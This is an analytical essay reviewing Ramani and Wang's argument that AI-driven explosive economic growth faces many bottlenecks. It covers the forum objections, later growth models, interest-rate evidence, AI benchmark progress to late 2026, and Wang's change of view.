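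The essay does not estimate how large the premium would be. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* works out one condition under which it would dominate. If the value of one more machine-made good falls by more than half each time the supply of such goods doubles, spending on them shrinks relative to spending on things only humans can provide. This has to happen eventually if there is any limit to the satisfaction people get from machine-made goods. In the extreme case, nearly all income is spent on things like concerts and sport, and everyone who still works provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas considers how human labor could survive machines that can replicate everything the economy now produces.

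The piano may be the best real example of a lasting human premium. Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group, writes in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* that hotels and bars still hire pianists more than a century after the invention of the self-playing piano. Listeners prefer a person. But Ozimek adds that live musicians face more competition from recordings than from self-playing pianos. So a human premium can last a long time and still leave most of the market to machines.

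By the time of *AI's Reluctant Believer*, a 2026 interview with Dialectic, Wang had changed his mind about much and had come to expect human-level AI within his lifetime. He still thought that a piece of writing could matter because a person had spent part of a short life on it, even if a machine's version was better.

The human premium also gives the essay's definition of transformative AI an odd consequence. If machines made every practical thing people need almost for free, and people spent their money on one another's performances and company, measured growth could be slow. AI would then not count as transformative under the essay's definition, though few people living in that world would agree.

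### What Ramani and Wang concluded

The most common reply Ramani and Wang had heard was that AI would soon automate AI research, improve itself very quickly and then overcome the other hurdles. They called this a narrow path. They argued that many of the same hurdles make AI research hard to automate, and that AI research is only part of all research, which is only part of the economy. People might have to overcome the other hurdles themselves before they could build an AI capable of doing so.

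Ramani and Wang guessed that AI would be a "prosaic" history-altering technology, comparable to the steam engine. The steam engine was also a general technology that raised growth and made the world unrecognizable, but it didn't push growth per person above 3% a year. They advised following progress in many fields instead of only the most exciting part of AI, and putting money and talent into the hardest problems. They also took low long-term interest rates as a sign that investors agreed with them.

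Ramani and Wang also argued that an AI would have to get past the same hurdles to become an autonomous, uncontrollable threat to humanity as it would to transform the economy. They therefore considered the most pressing harms to be those that already existed or were close, such as bias and misuse. This is the weakest step in the essay. Bottlenecks hold back an economy because it needs all of its essential parts to work, while a system could do a lot of damage with only a few abilities and without official approval.

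Despite the essay's confident title, Ramani and Wang did not rule out explosive growth, and they noted that the economic literature doesn't either. They wanted to temper expectations. They wrote that breakthroughs might come tomorrow or not for a very long time. They gave no dates or probabilities, which makes their argument more modest than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's and also harder to prove wrong. In their first footnote, they cited the work of Tom Davidson, a researcher who had argued that AI could bring explosive growth, as probably the best case against their own.

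## Objections to the essay and what has happened since

Soon after the essay appeared, David, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, shared it there, calling it "pretty shallow" but mostly worth thinking through. Another member, Aaron, wrote a long criticism. Ramani and Wang answered much of it and were willing to give up parts of their argument.

### The forum exchange

Aaron objected to the essay's estimate that a tenfold increase in computing would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He wrote that the biggest training runs then cost tens of millions, and that the essay's own table listed a run over 100 times larger than any known one at $28bn. Ramani and Wang said the estimate assumed that a lab wanted to finish training in three months instead of two years, and that they didn't want to argue about the exact limit. Another commenter noted that the price of computing halves about every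 two years, which makes it ten times cheaper in under seven.

Aaron was right about the money. Ramani and Wang's fallback argument was better. They argued that bigger models would still need regular scientific breakthroughs, and that extra scale might not bring the particular abilities that transformative growth requires.

Ramani and Wang also disagreed with Aaron about how long AI development would need people. The essay cited Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, as an example of humans staying involved. Aaron answered that the method's main purpose is to replace most human ratings with ratings from a model. Ramani and Wang replied that the important step is going from one human to none, not from many to one, and they doubted that safety researchers would hand over high-stakes decisions to AI. Aaron agreed that this seemed bad but expected it to happen anyway.

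That reply works only against the claim that growth could be unlimited. Cutting the human share of the work from 10% to 0.1% raises the ceiling on output from 10 times its original level to 1,000 times, by the formula used for buildings and think pieces. An economy could grow extremely fast for decades before the last 0.1% limited its growth.

Aaron had seen enough successes with synthetic data, meaning training text written by models, to think the trend would more likely than not continue for two years. Ramani and Wang called synthetic data a wide-open problem. They argued that if anyone knew what made human data good, labs wouldn't keep hiring experts to write more of it. They suggested training a very small model on a small data set, having it double the data, and checking whether the next model improved or stalled. But a very small model's output doesn't contain much for the next model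 to learn, so a failure would be weak evidence about large models.

Aaron's best point was that the essay moved from claiming that some of these hurdles might matter to claiming that AI must clear all of them, which is much harder to defend. Ramani and Wang accepted that the hurdles may overlap, but said that any hurdle could hold back growth unless someone shows that it is part of another. Their argument is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of explosive growth, but it doesn't establish that such growth is, in the words of the essay's title, "really, really hard" to achieve.

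### Can AI clear the hurdles itself?

Later work partly supports the essay's reply that the same hurdles would slow the automation of AI research.

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sets out the simplest version of the feedback loop. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. But new ideas also get harder to find, so the loop can speed up or fade. The usual test is whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it. If it has, the returns look strong enough for each doubling to come sooner than the last.

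Some research, however, has to happen in sequence. A hundred copies of a researcher can run a hundred experiments at once, given enough chips, but they can't finish a month-long experiment in seven hours. Google DeepMind's 2026 report *From AGI to ASI* raises a similar problem. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person across most mental work, and ASI is artificial superintelligence.) According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary, *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, *From AGI to ASI* argues that fully automated AI research could produce an intelligence explosion, but that digital researchers would still have to wait for experiments, especially physical ones. This is close to the essay's example of a scientist moving fluids between test tubes. But waiting for experiments only delays progress, and a delay of a few years would not be enough to support the essay's conclusion.

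Competition between firms could be another brake. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that choose between combining closely related ideas and distant ones. Distant combinations fail more often but earn more when they work, because the inventor has a better product to sell until a rival replaces it. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps rivals, so each success earns money for less time. Under some conditions, firms become more ambitious as AI takes over the first research tasks and then less ambitious as it takes over more.

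That result is theoretical, but there is some evidence that AI narrows research. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. It found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5%. Counting papers would therefore overstate how much AI has sped up discovery.

### Does the argument prove too much?

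The essay's reasoning might seem to imply that railroads, electricity and computers couldn't have mattered, since they all faced bottlenecks too. The essay's comparison with the steam engine answers this objection well, because an invention can matter a great deal without raising growth above its previous limit.

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, and two co-authors developed the model of automated research that the essay relied on. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones calls bottlenecks "weak links". Computers can invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones points out that a desktop computer now gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Growth in the United States has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

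The Industrial Revolution is harder to explain with bottlenecks, because growth had been far closer to zero before it and then accelerated despite plenty of them. Ramani and Wang acknowledge that growth has accelerated before. Bottlenecks explain well why growth has been steady since the Industrial Revolution, but they don't show that it can't accelerate again. Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise growth rates, though weak links would slow the process.

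### Is growth the right test for risk?

Aaron also objected to the essay's claim about dangerous AI, arguing that a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon doesn't need the economy to grow first. Aaron conceded that an AI capable of threatening humanity could probably also transform the economy, so the technical hurdles still matter. The authors' main reply on the forum didn't address this objection.

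Jones goes further and argues that weak links may speed up the risks of AI while slowing its benefits. Because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do great harm. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. This argument uses the essay's premise to challenge its conclusion about risk, though it fits the essay's concern about misuse.

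### What AI can do in late 2026

The essay's remarks about the limits of scale have aged badly. OpenAI released the delayed GPT-5 in August 2025, and by November 2026 its flagship was GPT-6.2 Astra. Ramani and Wang also quoted an analyst who thought it impractical to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), now expects AI investment to exceed what went into building the railroads, the electricity grid and the internet (Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*).

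The warning about a shortage of high-quality text has held up better, although its date of 2026 was too early. DeepMind's report still predicts a shortage, but at some point this decade, according to Wallstreetcn. It describes data from simulations, from AI agents' own experience and from models that spend longer reasoning as a possible but uncertain way to fill the gap.

The physical world remains a plausible bottleneck. Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, argues that current AI is good at recombining concepts people have already defined but cannot discover new ones. A model trained only on science from before Newton would struggle to arrive at general relativity, however much data it had. If Lerchner is right, AI would have to test new concepts through physical experiments, and its progress would depend on how quickly those experiments can be run.

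The essay was too gloomy about self-driving even when it came out. It quoted a claim that researchers had "comprehensively failed" to make AI drivers, but Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. But the industry's timing forecasts were as poor as the essay reported.

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of the essay because it uses real paid freelance projects. It counts how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

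In the forum exchange, Ramani and Wang had argued that AI does best on tasks with a clear benchmark, and that benchmark scores eventually stop measuring what people want. Paid projects partly avoid this problem because somebody wanted the work enough to pay for it. But the index is still a fixed list of remote tasks, so it leaves out work like building houses and nursing patients.

Both results are compatible with the bottleneck argument. Suppose every project takes the same amount of work, and AI does 41.3% of them for free while people do the rest as before. Output could then rise to at most 1.7 times its old level, compared with 1.03 times when AI could do 2.5%. The limit is still low, but it has risen a lot in 13 months. The essay's examples treat the share of work that AI can do as fixed, so they don't cover what happens when that share rises this quickly.

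### What has happened to growth

The economic evidence is much closer to what Ramani and Wang expected. Georgieva estimated in October 2026 that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. The same boost would raise US growth from its usual 2% to 2.5%, and output would double in about 28 years instead of 35. That would be a large gain, but growth would remain below the 3% ceiling. Georgieva's figure is a projection, so it can't confirm the essay's argument.

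Georgieva also distinguishes two ways AI can raise growth. Building data centers and buying chips add to demand now, particularly in the United States and the Asian countries that supply hardware. The lasting gain would come later, if firms use AI to produce more with the same amount of work. Strong output figures during a construction boom therefore don't show that AI is making workers more productive.

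The evidence on jobs is similar. According to IMF research, AI could affect about 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies, but Georgieva saw no apparent effect on the job market as a whole. There were some early signs of one in Asia and the Pacific, where demand for workers had fallen about 10% in the occupations most exposed to AI.

### The interest-rate test

Financial markets offer a way to check expectations before the growth arrives. The essay cited a 2023 study by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, who looked at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. Either belief should raise long-term rates. In a standard model,

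$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. If θ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% adds eight percentage points to the interest rate. Fear of extinction raises ρ because it makes people value the future less.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real interest rates on 10-, 30- and 50-year loans were low, and concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Ramani and Wang joked in a caption that readers who disagreed should bet against bonds, whose prices fall when rates rise.

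Low interest rates in 2023 were good evidence of what investors believed, but investors may not have thought much about AI. The boom has also made rates harder to interpret. According to Georgieva, the largest data-center companies' share of investment-grade bond issuance rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years, with government debt already high. Heavy borrowing can raise rates even if nobody expects explosive growth, so a rise would no longer be clear evidence against the essay. If rates stayed low despite this borrowing, that would be stronger evidence for the essay than low rates were in 2023.

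### Newer models of growth

Economists have since quantified the bottleneck argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide work in the main American sectors into tasks that people or machines can do. They estimate that machines' productivity at a task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a machine that starts level with a worker is more than four times as productive after 50 years. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. It accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists.

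The remaining human tasks hold the economy back through the Baumol effect. Jones gives the example of software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer. The example is less convincing for AI, which can also take over tasks in law, medicine and accounting that fall outside that 2%.

Forecasts from Jones and Tonetti's model vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes figures from their paper in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In the fastest scenario, which assumes that everything improves as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blog's author expects at least 30% by then because automation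 will happen sooner than Jones allows. Jones and Tonetti marked their March 2026 version as preliminary and said the numbers might change. Still, growth of 13% is well within Ramani and Wang's definition of transformative, so a person can accept the weak-links argument and still expect fast growth.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue the other side. The essay had cited Tom Davidson's earlier case for explosive growth. Basil Halperin co-wrote the interest-rate study and had read a draft of the essay.

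Their model treats research as a network in which progress in one sector helps the others. Better software might help chip designers, and better chips then help software researchers. Davidson and colleagues add a second loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

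In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a "singularity" within six years, meaning growth that becomes infinite in a limited time. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No real economy could do that, so the result is better read as a sign of very rapid acceleration than as a forecast.

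Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. Each further step of automation raises the limit on output, so an economy that keeps automating the remaining work may never be held at any one limit for long. This is the most serious challenge to the essay, because explosive growth follows even with bottlenecks. The disagreement is now mostly about how fast automation will spread through the whole economy, and the jump in the Remote Labor Index is evidence about only one part of that economy.

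### Wang's change of mind

Wang came slowly to expect AGI within his lifetime. He told Dialectic that he had spent five years testing models on problems he knew well enough to spot cheating, and that the results kept contradicting his predictions.

Ramani's 2025 annual letter attributes AI progress to growth in computing power, an idea he calls the "compute theory of everything". According to MBI Deep Dives' *The Compute Theory of Everything*, the phrase comes from a letter by Samuel Albanie, who drew on two essays by Hans Moravec. By contrast, the 2023 essay had cited Moravec as a reason to doubt that progress in language would carry over to robots.

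In his 2025 letter, excerpted on a blog, Zhengdong Wang extends the theory to the time before computers. He borrows the economist Herbert Simon's view that companies are also systems for processing information. Their costs fall predictably as they produce more, much as computing has become cheaper. Wang suggests that the trend might go back 400 years, to the invention of the joint-stock company. If so, it has continued for centuries without growth per person ever staying above 3%. The theory is therefore a better reason to expect continued progress in AI than to expect explosive economic growth.

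Some of Wang's newer views grew out of his older ones. In 2023 he and Ramani wrote that a well-defined benchmark was a good sign that AI would beat it. By 2026 Wang was comparing AI to a "super laser" that solves whatever researchers focus it on, which leaves them to choose what to measure. He regards even AI that improves itself as a kind of search that postpones that choice. He also told Dialectic that automating tasks doesn't automate a job, because the job reorganizes around what is left, such as judgment and purpose. He still worries more about people misusing AI than about machines escaping control.

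These views are Wang's and are mainly about what AI will be able to do. Ramani's 2025 comments to Sun were about diffusion. A person could agree with both and expect human-level AI fairly soon but a long wait before it transforms the economy.
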